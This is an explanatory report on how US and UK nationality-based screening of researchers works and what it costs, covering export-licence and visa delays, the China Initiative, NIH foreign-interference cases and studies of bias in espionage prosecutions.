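# What nationality-based screening costs international science and foreign-born researchers

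## What nationality-based screening is and the forms it takes

Nationality-based screening is any rule that makes access to research, technology or computers depend on a person's citizenship or country of origin. Governments use it to keep knowledge with military or commercial value away from rival states. A university may need a licence to teach a foreign doctoral student how to build certain sensors. A consulate may refuse a visa because of the applicant's citizenship and former university. A government laboratory may not give a foreign visitor a computer account until its security office approves.

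Such rules can affect many people. In 2018 American universities had more than 1.2 million foreign students, according to *Export Controls* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Of these, 33% came from China and 22% from India. About 539,000 were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, including 112,622 doctoral students. Most studies of the harm screening does are also American and deal with researchers from China, so their findings may not hold for other countries or nationalities.

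### The official reason

GAO reported in 2020 that the FBI sees both a substantial benefit and a notable risk in having foreign students and scholars at American universities. Many contribute to advanced research, but some foreign actors acquire research illicitly and send it home, saving their governments years of work and a good deal of money. A Homeland Security official told Congress in 2019 that China, Iran and Russia were all doing this.

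By the time of GAO's *Export Controls* (2022), a second audit, several agencies had singled out China as probably the greatest threat. The State Department pointed to "military–civil fusion", China's strategy of organising civilian science to serve the armed forces as well. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence added that Chinese law requires Chinese organisations to share technology with the military and the security services. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security said that Beijing uses some professors and students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers in technical fields, as "nontraditional collectors". These people gather information, some of it legally, by joining in open research rather than by conventional spying.

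The same officials repeatedly told GAO that "only a small percentage" of foreign students and scholars threaten research security, but gave no figure. The figure matters because the value of any check depends on how many of the people it covers would do harm. GAO also did not treat nationality as sufficient evidence. It lists five warning signs for an individual: citizenship of a country of concern, level of study, field, source of funding and association with a suspect organisation.

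### Five facts about a person

People arguing about screening often conflate citizenship, immigration status, country of birth, ancestry and institutional affiliation. The same person can be treated differently depending on which of these a rule uses. For example, a rule restricting Chinese citizens would cover an engineering professor at an American university who was born in Shanghai, still holds a Chinese passport and has US permanent residence, but a rule exempting permanent residents would not.

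Citizenship is legal membership of a state. If a government contract admits only US citizens to a project, the professor cannot join it.

US export law treats people according to their immigration status, the legal basis on which they live in a country. It defines a *foreign person* as someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. A professor who is a permanent resident is therefore not a foreign person, and may receive export-controlled technology on the same terms as a citizen. A doctoral student from the same city who is on a student visa is a foreign person and may not. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) reports that the department's investigators had found firms breaking anti-discrimination law because they misunderstood export controls,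 which do not require employers to reserve jobs for citizens.

Federal rules do not define "foreign" consistently. One Justice Department regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person*, counts anyone physically in the United States as a US person, including citizens of a country of concern. Under that definition, a doctoral student from such a country is a US person while in the United States.

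Country of birth never changes, so a rule based on it would still apply to the professor after naturalisation. "Foreign-born researcher" is therefore a much wider category than "foreign person", because it includes many permanent residents and citizens whom export law does not treat as foreign.

Ancestry is an even broader criterion, since it would also cover the professor's American-born children. The export regulations do not use it, but GAO recorded that members of Congress, Asian-American organisations and university researchers had all raised the possibility that enforcement sometimes involves ethnic profiling.

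Affiliation-based screening checks a person's employers, funders and institutional ties, whatever the person's nationality. It finds nothing if the professor has no ties to a suspect organisation. It does find a second salary from a Chinese military university, whether the person drawing it is the professor or a colleague born in Ohio.

### The deemed-export rule

US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's own country, usually called a *deemed export*. Universities deal with two versions of this rule. The State Department applies one to military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the other, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), to less sensitive military items and to "dual-use" items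 with both civilian and military applications, such as computers, lasers and sensors.

A university first considers the information itself. Under the EAR, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, so a blueprint may count as technology even when the finished machine does not. Source code also counts, but object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, does not. Almost everything in the United States falls under the EAR unless an exclusion applies, but BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns against concluding that a licence is therefore necessary. Much ordinary technology is not on the Commerce Control List, the department's catalogue of sensitive items, and generally needs no licence.

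BIS recognises two main forms of release. A foreign person may inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or someone may pass it on in speech or writing. Under the EAR, seeing the outside of a controlled instrument is not a release if it reveals none of the technology or source code. Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99*, guidance from a US national laboratory, gives more everyday examples, such as lab notes, user manuals, technical diagrams and meetings about controlled technology. Letting someone operate controlled equipment can also count as a release if it conveys enough of the know-how.

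Whether the rule applies then depends on who receives the information. Citizens, permanent residents and protected persons are exempt. The rule covers everyone else, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* lists tourists, students, scholars, airline crew and diplomats as examples.

The university has to decide which country those people count as coming from, and the two departments use different rules. Commerce looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residence. State counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship, and any country of permanent residence. Suppose a researcher gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian and now works in Boston on a visa. Commerce treats a release to this researcher as an export to Canada, while State treats it as an export to both Canada and China. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* describes State as looking at country of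 birth, which gives the same result for most people. If someone's status is unclear, BIS offers a ruling that decides the country by the person's affiliations, according to its *Deemed exports*. These include family, professional, financial and employment ties.

Commerce requires a licence for a foreign researcher only where shipping the same technology to the researcher's home country would require one. The application guidelines in BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* ask for the person's place of birth, schools, jobs since graduation and military service, plus a letter explaining the work and the applicant's technology control plan (its written rules on who may reach controlled technology). Gaps in the CV need explaining, and an incomplete file is likely to lengthen the wait. BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if its policy towards the home country allows it,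 the risk of diversion is acceptable and the employer accepts the licence conditions. A researcher with a spotless record can therefore be refused because of policy towards the home country. The conditions normally limit the person to the minimum technology the job needs, for two years.

The *fundamental research exclusion* keeps most university work out of this procedure. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The EAR does not cover information that arises from such research if the researchers intend to publish it. The ITAR has a similar provision. Published information and the content of catalogue courses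 are also outside the rules.

According to GAO, 95 universities filed 464 licence applications under the EAR from fiscal year 2016 to 2020, and only 76 were for deemed exports. US universities had more than 2 million foreign students and scholars in 2019. The small number of applications does not prove that the rule has little effect, because the university files no application when a professor leaves a foreign student off a controlled project.

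The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled technology used in it. If a company lends a university its proprietary chip designs under a non-disclosure agreement, a foreign student may need a licence to see them, even though the student could freely read the project's planned paper. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft to remove proprietary information it supplied, or to protect a patent, provided that the delay is temporary. But if a government sponsor reserves the right to block publication or bars non-citizens from taking part, the results fall outside the exclusion until the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish, so one nationality restriction can lead to another. University representatives told GAO that Defense Department staff misunderstood the term, and the department conceded that some had applied it inconsistently.

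### Other forms of screening

The breadth of the exclusion limits what security agencies can do. Enforcement officials told GAO that foreign adversaries mainly target research that export controls do not cover, and that the agencies have no authority to keep foreign persons away from it. Several other measures can apply to this open research, or to people before they gain access to it.

Screening begins with visa checks, before a researcher arrives. In May 2020 the White House suspended entry for some Chinese graduate students and postdoctoral researchers associated with organisations that support military–civil fusion. The order screened people by affiliation as well as nationality.

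Investigations of grant holders concern people already in post. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest federal funder of university research, warned universities that foreign talent-recruitment programmes could lead grant holders to divert intellectual property abroad. That year the Justice Department opened its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage linked to China, which it ended in 2022. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 told funding agencies to require researchers to disclose outside posts, support and affiliations. This requirement applies to everyone, so on paper it is based on affiliation rather than nationality.

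Government laboratories can require foreign nationals to get approval before they enter a site or log in to its computers, even for unclassified work. Export licensing depends on whether controlled technology will be transferred, whereas these access rules can apply to visitors who won't see any.

A government can also bar foreigners from using a product. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic, on security grounds (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

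### Four kinds of cost

American science relies heavily on the people these measures screen. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, found in a 2019 study cited by GAO that collaboration with foreign students and scholars was critical to the country's lead in science and engineering. It also found that foreign students filled a need for talent that would otherwise go unmet.

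Screening can harm that work in four ways. Delay is the time a researcher spends waiting for a licence, a visa or an account. Lost collaboration means joint projects that scientists end, or never start, because working together has become risky or slow. Lost output is the research that would otherwise have appeared, which economists usually measure in papers, citations or patents. Departure covers researchers who leave the country and students who decide not to come. These students are harder to count because they leave no record in the country they avoided.

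Adding the four effects together could count the same loss more than once. A long delay may cause a scientist to leave, and the departure then shows up again as missing papers. The size of a loss also depends on whether it is measured for one country or for world science. If a chemist moves from Michigan to Beijing and keeps publishing, the United States loses a chemist, but world science may lose very little. The end of a collaboration can leave both countries worse off.

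## How long researchers wait for export licences and visas

A university must have an export licence before it gives a foreign researcher controlled technology, and by then the researcher may already have waited for a visa. Governments publish some figures on both delays, but the licence figures mostly cover shipments of goods, so they are only a rough guide to how long researchers wait for one.

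### From the university office to a decision

Suppose a Chinese postdoctoral researcher, working in the United States on a temporary visa, needs the design files for an industrial laser. A company has lent them to the laboratory in confidence, so the fundamental research exclusion does not cover them. The university's export control officer first classifies the technology by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List. That entry and the researcher's country determine whether the university needs a licence.

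Officers can classify an item themselves or, if they are unsure, ask BIS for an official classification. Under *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on processing applications, a classification should take no more than 14 days. In fiscal 2023 the average was 201 days, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. That average covers 3,700 requests from all kinds of exporter, including 1,100 about encryption, so a university's request about a laser could take much more or less time.

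Next, the officer assembles the file on the researcher and the work. BIS starts counting the processing time only when it registers the application in its computer system. It can return a faulty application before or after registration, and it treats a resubmitted application as new, so the count starts over.

BIS has nine days after registering an application for its first review. It checks the classification and asks for anything missing. It can then approve the application, give notice that it intends to refuse, say that no licence is needed, or refer the case to other agencies. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval or refusal, and must give legal grounds if it recommends refusal. If an agency misses the deadline, BIS proceeds as though that agency had no objection.

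When the agencies agree, a decision should therefore be possible by about day 39. When they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair has 14 days to decide. A dissenting agency can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. Agencies have five days to lodge each appeal, and the Advisory Committee and the Review Board each have 11 days to vote. Together with the first 39 days, these steps take up to 90 days, the overall limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President.

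A case that agencies contest at every level thus has a 90-day timetable, but few cases go that far. Of the 37,943 applications that BIS processed in fiscal 2023, 614 reached the Operating Committee and 45 went on to the Advisory Committee.

A researcher can still wait four months for a licence without BIS breaking the 90-day limit, because some days do not count towards it. BIS excludes the days an applicant takes to answer its questions, and it can also exclude the time it spends checking a recipient's identity and reliability or consulting other governments.

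A refusal takes longer. BIS must notify the university within five days of deciding to refuse and say what changes, if any, would make it reconsider. The university has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the university then has 45 days to appeal.

### What the researcher cannot do in the meantime

Until the licence arrives, the postdoc may not read the design files or hear colleagues discuss their contents. According to GAO, if research uses controlled technology and is not meant for publication, a foreign person generally cannot take part until the university has a licence.

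The postdoc can still work on open projects and read published papers, so a delay does more harm when more of the job needs the controlled technology. Someone hired only for the laser project may have almost nothing to do, while a doctoral student who needs one restricted manual can probably work around it for a couple of months.

Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*, an article about an advisory committee's 2007 review of the system, explained that a researcher needed a separate licence for each controlled technology. In 2003, when licences normally lasted two years, BIS reported that about 30% of deemed-export applications were for renewals or for more advanced technology than the existing licence allowed. It attributed this mainly to the time people needed to obtain permanent residence or citizenship, which was often longer than the licence lasted. Licences now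 generally last four years, so renewals are probably less common, but one granted at the start of a five-year doctorate would still expire before the student finished.

Universities also wait much longer if they ask for an official classification before applying for a licence. At the fiscal 2023 averages, the two steps would have taken 239 days, about a third of a two-year postdoctoral appointment. A university that classified the technology itself would have waited 38 days, or about 5% of the appointment.

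### Average waits for all licences

BIS's averages cover every kind of export licence. The 2024 and 2025 averages are for calendar years and come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The 2023 average is for the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. BIS published the fiscal 2002 average, and Export Law Blog summarised BIS figures for 2010 to 2014. The fiscal 2022 figure comes from a BIS official's testimony, in a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post.

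| Period | Average days per application |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2002 | 39 |
| 2010 | 31 |
| 2014 | 23 |
| Fiscal 2022 | about 40 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 38 |
| Calendar 2024 | 60 |
| Calendar 2025 | 62 |

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, roughly a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. It described its work as expeditious because the average processing time was still well under 90 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown late in the year. The shutdown may have lengthened the 2025 average, but the slowdown had already happened in 2024.

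The fiscal 2025 report gives no separate figures for deemed exports. BIS's *Deemed Export Licensing Archive* lists editions of these statistics going back to 2014, but the newest one on its licensing-data page covers 2018 to 2022, before the slowdown.

The average for all applications probably doesn't describe a foreign researcher's wait, because many of those applications have little in common with, for example, a Chinese postdoc's request for laser designs. Almost a third of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for military items that had moved from the State Department's list to Commerce's, such as aircraft parts, and another sixth were for firearms and related goods. The leading buyers of the military items were Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom.

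In fiscal 2022, export licence applications involving China took about 77 days on average, nearly twice the average for all applications, according to the testimony in the South China Morning Post. These averages cover only applications that BIS has finished processing, so a case held for a year does not affect them until it closes.

Technology companies report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters in early 2026 and received 31 substantive responses. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents said their reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 33% said more than 300. Some complained of especially long delays for deemed exports, but CSIS did not measure these separately.

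CSIS reached its respondents through trade associations with an interest in faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. About two-thirds of respondents were in the semiconductor industry. The survey is therefore weak evidence about exporters in general. It is also consistent with BIS's average, because chip companies could be waiting six months while routine applications go through in weeks.

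A second survey deals more directly with research staffing. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35% of respondents cited delays to deemed-export licences, along with trouble recruiting foreign nationals and staffing research projects. This sample was also small, and it was drawn from companies that do business with China and want fewer obstacles to it. The result at least suggests that these delays are a practical problem for some employers.

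It is less clear why licensing slowed. Staffing may be part of the reason, but it can't explain all of it. In June 2025 GAO reported that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, although its workload had grown. Staffing was just as flat in 2023, when the average wait was 38 days. Several companies told CSIS that BIS was holding applications for China at the final stage while it waited for guidance from its leadership. Companies that listed China as a main market had a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, though there were only seven others.

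In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also wrote that the Commerce Department had lost about 20% of its staff, and asked BIS how many applications it had received and processed. Comparing the two numbers would help show whether a fall in completed applications reflected weaker demand or a growing backlog. A bipartisan bill of April 2026 would direct BIS to decide on applications within 90 days, report more to Congress and undergo a GAO audit (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*).

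### What universities apply for

Universities account for less than 1% of licence applications. GAO found that from 2014 to 2018, BIS reviewed 680 applications from American universities and approved 74%. It denied eight, for exports to China, Iran and Russia. The State Department received 597 and approved about 79%. It denied six, for Mexico, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and one combination of countries. Both sets of figures include deemed exports as well as physical shipments, such as a biological sample posted to a laboratory abroad.

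Universities failed to get a licence more often than the number of denials suggests. BIS approves, denies or returns an application without action, so about 168 of the 680 applications, a quarter, must have been returned. The State Department told GAO that it treats such a return as a denial without prejudice, and that it usually returns applications because documents are missing or because it lacks confidence in some part of the transaction. The university can apply again, but the researcher has no access in the meantime.

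Most of the approvals were for countries other than China. The leading destinations for BIS approvals were the United Arab Emirates (44), France (41), Germany (40), Cuba (32) and China (31). A quarter of State Department approvals covered several countries. Among the rest, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada were the most common destinations, and China was not in the top ten.

The 31 approvals in five years, including those for shipments, average about six a year. In 2018 about 170,000 Chinese students were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics at American universities, so almost none of them can have been working under a Commerce licence. Most would not have needed one, because their research was open. Others may have needed one but stayed off the project, and GAO's data do not distinguish between the two groups.

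Employers outside universities use deemed-export licences far more than universities do. Universities filed 76 applications in fiscal 2016 to 2020, or about 15 a year. After the 2007 review, the NFTC, a trade association for American exporters, put the total from all employers at 900 to 1,000 a year. Refusal is rare even for Chinese nationals, who worry officials most. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) reports that BIS denied 3 of 482 licences to release controlled technology to them in 2020. For people whose employers apply, the main burden is probably the wait.

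### Why few applications need not mean a small burden

A low refusal rate is reassuring only if the people who needed licences applied for them. In the laser project, the university could apply for a licence for the postdoc and wait. The professor running the project could instead give the controlled part of the work to an American student, ask the company for unrestricted files, or turn the project down.

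The longer an export licence takes, the more reason a professor has to give the work to someone who doesn't need one. Doing so avoids months of uncertainty at little disadvantage to the professor, but the foreign postdoc loses the experience and perhaps a place on a paper. Slower licensing could therefore reduce the number of applications while increasing the harm to foreign researchers.

CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices*, an analysis by a Georgetown University research centre, points out that firms seldom spend time and money on an application they expect BIS to refuse, so the approval rate overstates the odds of getting a licence. In the CSIS survey, 20% of respondents were restructuring their operations to avoid certain categories of controlled item. Several had stopped pursuing some business because they could not predict how long a licence would take.

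There is less evidence about universities. University officials told GAO that the Defense Department's confusion over fundamental research may limit the work they can do for the department. This suggests some work was lost, but GAO did not count the projects universities declined or the foreign researchers they left out. Counting them would require asking professors, because no form records these decisions.

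Export licensing may affect relatively few people, since most university research is meant for publication and needs no licence. The burden probably falls heavily on a minority, mainly in engineering and applied science, where companies or defence agencies are more likely to supply restricted material. The published figures are not detailed enough to show how large that minority is.

### American visa checks

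Visa checks come before export licensing and can block more of a researcher's work, because a researcher without an export licence can usually work on something else, while one without a visa cannot enter the country.

The main American security check on foreign scientists is Visas Mantis. When a consular officer thinks an applicant might gain access to sensitive technology and pass it on unlawfully, the officer asks Washington for a security opinion before issuing the visa. These reviews caused serious delays after the attacks of September 2001. In 2004, GAO reported that the check had taken an average of 67 days in a sample of cases involving science students and scholars from spring 2003. A student admitted in April could miss the start of the autumn term because of such delays.

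By November 2004 the average wait had fallen to about 15 days, according to a follow-up audit GAO published in 2005. The State Department had assigned more staff to the reviews, given consular officers better guidance on which cases to refer, and settled each agency's responsibilities. In early 2005 the government also made clearances last longer, up to four years for students, so that someone who went home for a holiday would not necessarily have to repeat the check. The wait fell by more than three-quarters while the security review stayed in place, which suggests that much of the original delay was administrative.

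Proclamation 10043, issued by the White House in May 2020, bars certain Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It applies to those who have studied at, worked for, done research for or received funding from an organisation that supports China's military–civil fusion strategy. Undergraduates are exempt.

The proclamation did not name the organisations, so students could not check before applying whether their former university was covered. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, and in fiscal 2021 consular officers refused nearly 2,000 applications on the same ground. These figures exclude people who decided not to apply, and they do not show how many of those excluded would have done harm.

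### Britain's clearance scheme

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to obtain a security certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa. In 2021 the government extended the scheme to researchers. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other allied countries are exempt, so two people applying for the same laboratory post can face different requirements because of their nationality.

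Official guidance has told applicants to allow at least 30 working days, or about six weeks, for the certificate. The visa application comes afterwards, so the two waits add up. Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to Foreign Office figures that the Guardian reported in 2023. Some of the increase after 2020 must come from the extension to researchers, which meant that more people needed certificates. The totals do not show how far the government also became stricter, because they do not include how many people applied each year.

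## The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

Export licensing and visa checks screen researchers before they get access to technology or enter the country. In 2018 the Justice Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned to researchers who were already in the United States and had that access. The Justice Department brought criminal cases under its China Initiative, and the NIH wrote to universities about scientists who held its grants. The agencies usually accused these scientists of hiding a Chinese job, grant or company from the agency funding their research, and accused few of them of spying.

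### From espionage to grant forms

The Justice Department announced the China Initiative in November 2018 as a campaign against trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021), FBI Director Christopher Wray said in 2020 that the bureau had about 1,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal American technology. In April 2021 he told Congress that it had about 2,000 open economic-espionage cases linked to the Chinese government.

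Far fewer people were prosecuted. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, counts 148 individual defendants. Journalists at MIT Technology Review built a public database of 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been convicted by December 2021. Not all of the rest had been cleared, because many cases were still pending and some defendants lived in China, out of reach of American courts.

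Other counts differ because the department never defined a China Initiative case, as it said when it declined to comment on an analysis carried by the South China Morning Post. It had also removed several failed prosecutions from its website. In the analysis, only 20% of the cases alleged economic espionage, and most of those were unresolved. Three involved a claim that someone had passed secrets to Chinese agents.

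Cases against academics often began with a federal grant application, which requires applicants to list their other posts and sources of research money. An applicant who leaves out a Chinese professorship risks a charge of making a false statement to a federal agency. If the agency then pays the grant, prosecutors can add a charge of wire fraud, on the theory that the applicant obtained the money by deception. They have to show that the omission was deliberate and that it mattered to the agency, but they don't have to show that anyone stole secrets. The evidence can be easy to find, because a scientist who conceals a Chinese grant from an American agency may still thank the funder in a published paper.

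The best-known failed prosecution was that of Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a naturalised US citizen. The FBI arrested him in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of failing to disclose ties to China in his grant applications, and he was indicted for wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. More than 170 MIT professors signed a letter supporting him, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). The court dismissed every charge on 20 January 2022, after prosecutors concluded that they could no longer prove the case at trial. Chen wrote that he and his family went through "a living hell" for 371 days. The deemed-export rule did not apply to him because he was a citizen, but he still came under scrutiny for his ties to China.

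The case of Song-Guo Zheng, an immunology researcher at Ohio State University, ended differently. He had NIH grants as well as undisclosed positions and shares in foreign companies. Lauer (2021), in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, wrote that if NIH had known, it would have refused the grants or taken steps to protect them. Zheng pleaded guilty to making false statements, and in May 2021 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. NIH had a real grievance because it had paid for research without knowing who else had a stake in it. But his conviction, for lying to a funder, did not establish that he had stolen anything.

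Critics argue that many such cases should never have been criminal. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, describe the prosecutions of Feng Tao and Anming Hu, two more academics, as turning employment or administrative matters into crimes. Hu was acquitted in 2021. Gorski and Toomey also cite an earlier case, which shows that the initiative expanded an existing practice. In 2015 the government accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sharing sensitive technology with China, and later dropped all the charges.

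### How NIH found its cases

NIH's investigations involved more scientists than the China Initiative and attracted less publicity. NIH began contacting institutions in July 2018, and on 20 August its director, Francis Collins, sent universities an open letter about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that the investigations were not formally specific to China, and links them to a fall in citations for scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues.

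According to Lauer, then head of NIH's outside grants, law enforcement had referred 75 scientists to NIH by June 2021, and institutions had reported 56 themselves. Another 83 cases came from anonymous tips, NIH staff who noticed discrepancies between grant records and publications, and similar sources. For example, a paper might name a second employer in Shanghai that the grant file did not mention.

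NIH then wrote to the university. NIH's "compliance reviews" are not government investigations, and it does not employ the scientists, so the university had to investigate the allegation and decide what to do about the scientist. In *Pall of Suspicion*, an article in *Science*, Mervis (2023) reported that universities treated these inquiries as confidential personnel matters. Of the five scientists whose cases he described, one had fought back successfully, winning a large settlement from the university that had dismissed her.

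Universities were not neutral judges in these cases. They depend on NIH for future grants and may have to return money from past ones, which gives them a reason to settle quickly. A professor facing an internal inquiry may get neither the public hearing nor the demanding standard of proof that a professor facing a criminal charge gets.

Some of the conduct was still serious. Lauer describes several anonymised scenarios based on real cases. In one, a scientist at an American medical school secretly held a six-month contract with a foreign university, which provided a laboratory and more than $500,000 a year. The scientist had a successful NIH proposal translated and submitted to a foreign agency, which also funded it, and then told NIH there was no new support to report. The medical school repaid more than $1 million. In another scenario, a scientist received confidential grant applications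 for peer review and sent them to colleagues in China.

Other agencies made similar checks on a smaller scale. The National Science Foundation, which funds most non-medical fields, suspended 24 grants, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025).

### Counting the scientists and the lost jobs

Published totals for lost jobs range from 54 to 122, mainly because they come from different dates. *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* (Mervis, 2020) gives the lowest. NIH has since issued its own summaries, including three editions of *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Lauer and Valdez, 2022; Lauer and Valdez, 2024; and the newest, Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026).

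| Date of count | Scientists NIH raised with institutions | Jobs lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 189 | 54 | Mervis |
| June 2021 | 214 | 79 | Lauer |
| August 2022 | 241 | 100 | Lauer and Valdez |
| March 2023 | 246 | 103 | Mervis |
| October 2024 | 263 | 116 | Lauer and Valdez |
| June 2026 | 273 | 122 | Valdez and colleagues |

"Jobs lost" covers dismissals and resignations, and the 2021 figure explicitly includes early retirements. NIH does not say how many people left under pressure.

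In June 2020 The Washington Times (2020) reported 399 "scientists of possible concern", more than twice the number in the table for the same month. The higher figure appears to include everyone NIH had concerns about, even scientists it never contacted a university about. By June 2026 NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and had contacted institutions about 273 (38%) of them.

Of those 273 scientists, 122 (45%) lost their jobs. Universities kept another 57 but removed them from NIH grants, so about two-thirds lost access to the agency's funding. Only three (about 1%) were convicted of crimes, so the penalty usually came from an employer rather than a court. The government recovered or reached agreement on $39.6 million in 55 cases. Justice Department action settled only six of those cases, but they accounted for $17.7 million of the total.

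NIH reports at least one serious violation, such as an undisclosed grant or talent-programme award, in 86% of the cases, and no violation in 4%. Most of the allegations that NIH took to universities therefore had some basis. But NIH already had reason to suspect these people, so the 86% figure cannot be applied to grant holders in general. A missing disclosure is also not evidence of espionage. Lauer wrote that violators were a small proportion of scientists at American institutions and that the response must not create a hostile environment for the rest.

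The reviews also took a long time. JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers 'Trusted Asians' Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024) reported that 61 were still open in May 2024, when NIH was trying to distance itself from the Justice Department's programme. The number had fallen to 26 by June 2026. Nearly 60% of all cases date from 2018 and 2019, so some scientists probably spent years under review.

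### Why neutral rules selected people of Chinese descent

Neither the law on false statements nor NIH's disclosure rule mentions nationality. One of the three convictions NIH lists is that of Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard.

About three-quarters of the 273 scientists had described themselves to NIH as Asian, and China was the country of concern in 89% of cases. Lauer and Valdez noted that NIH does not collect data on citizenship or national origin. Its figures therefore cannot show how many of the scientists were foreign nationals, or how many of the Asian scientists had Chinese ancestry.

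NIH says this is because the Chinese government and Chinese institutions had recruited heavily among such scientists, and that must be part of the reason. A researcher who grew up in China is more likely to have a former supervisor there, speak the language and be offered a summer laboratory. Even if all grant holders omitted foreign ties at the same rate, a search for undisclosed Chinese ties would still turn up mostly people of Chinese descent.

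The choice of country also mattered. The Justice Department named its programme after China and asked prosecutors to look for crimes linked to the country. All 53 NIH cases that came from the FBI concerned China, and 81% of the scientists in them were Asian and 6% white. Of the 85 cases that institutions reported themselves, 82% concerned China, and 64% of the scientists were Asian and 29% white. A single cancer centre reported a fifth of those 85 cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the mix of cases depended partly on who identified them.

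NIH found a serious violation in 51 of the FBI's 53 leads, a higher rate than in the cases its own staff had started. But the figures have no comparison group. To distinguish biased selection from a real difference in behaviour, NIH would have to check a random sample of grant holders, including people with ties to Germany or Japan, for the same omissions.

Such a check might well find many violations, because disclosure had been lax for years. Mazzocco and Mei (2022), in *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science*, think poor enforcement and weak institutional oversight probably contributed to the problem, especially because some fields had pressed scholars to collaborate abroad. Mervis writes that universities had praised Chinese-born faculty for such links until the NIH emails arrived. When many people have broken a rule that nobody enforced, the choice of whom to investigate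 largely determines who is punished.

### Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act

Two studies have tested for bias using court records from cases under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) covers 190 cases, with 276 defendants, brought between 1996 and 2020. Kim worked on the study with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans.

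People of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants up to 2008 and more than half from 2009. That increase is weak evidence of bias, because 46% of defendants over the whole period were accused of stealing for people or organisations in China. The differences in outcomes are more troubling. Of defendants with Western names, 11% were not convicted or pleaded guilty only to false statements or procedural offences, compared with 26% of those with Asian names and possibly as many as a third of Asian Americans. Courts also punished defendants of Asian descent about twice as severely and denied them bail five times as often.

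Kim describes the people in the 26% as possibly "falsely accused", a stronger claim than the records support. Some guilty defendants win in court, and others may plead to a lesser offence as part of a bargain. Court files do not usually record race, so the researchers inferred it from names. They also presumed that defendants were US citizens unless an indictment or press release said otherwise.

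The Justice Department also issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese heritage, compared with 51% of those with Western names, according to MIT Technology Review's account of the study. A scientist who follows the news would therefore get an exaggerated idea of how much of this crime involves Chinese people.

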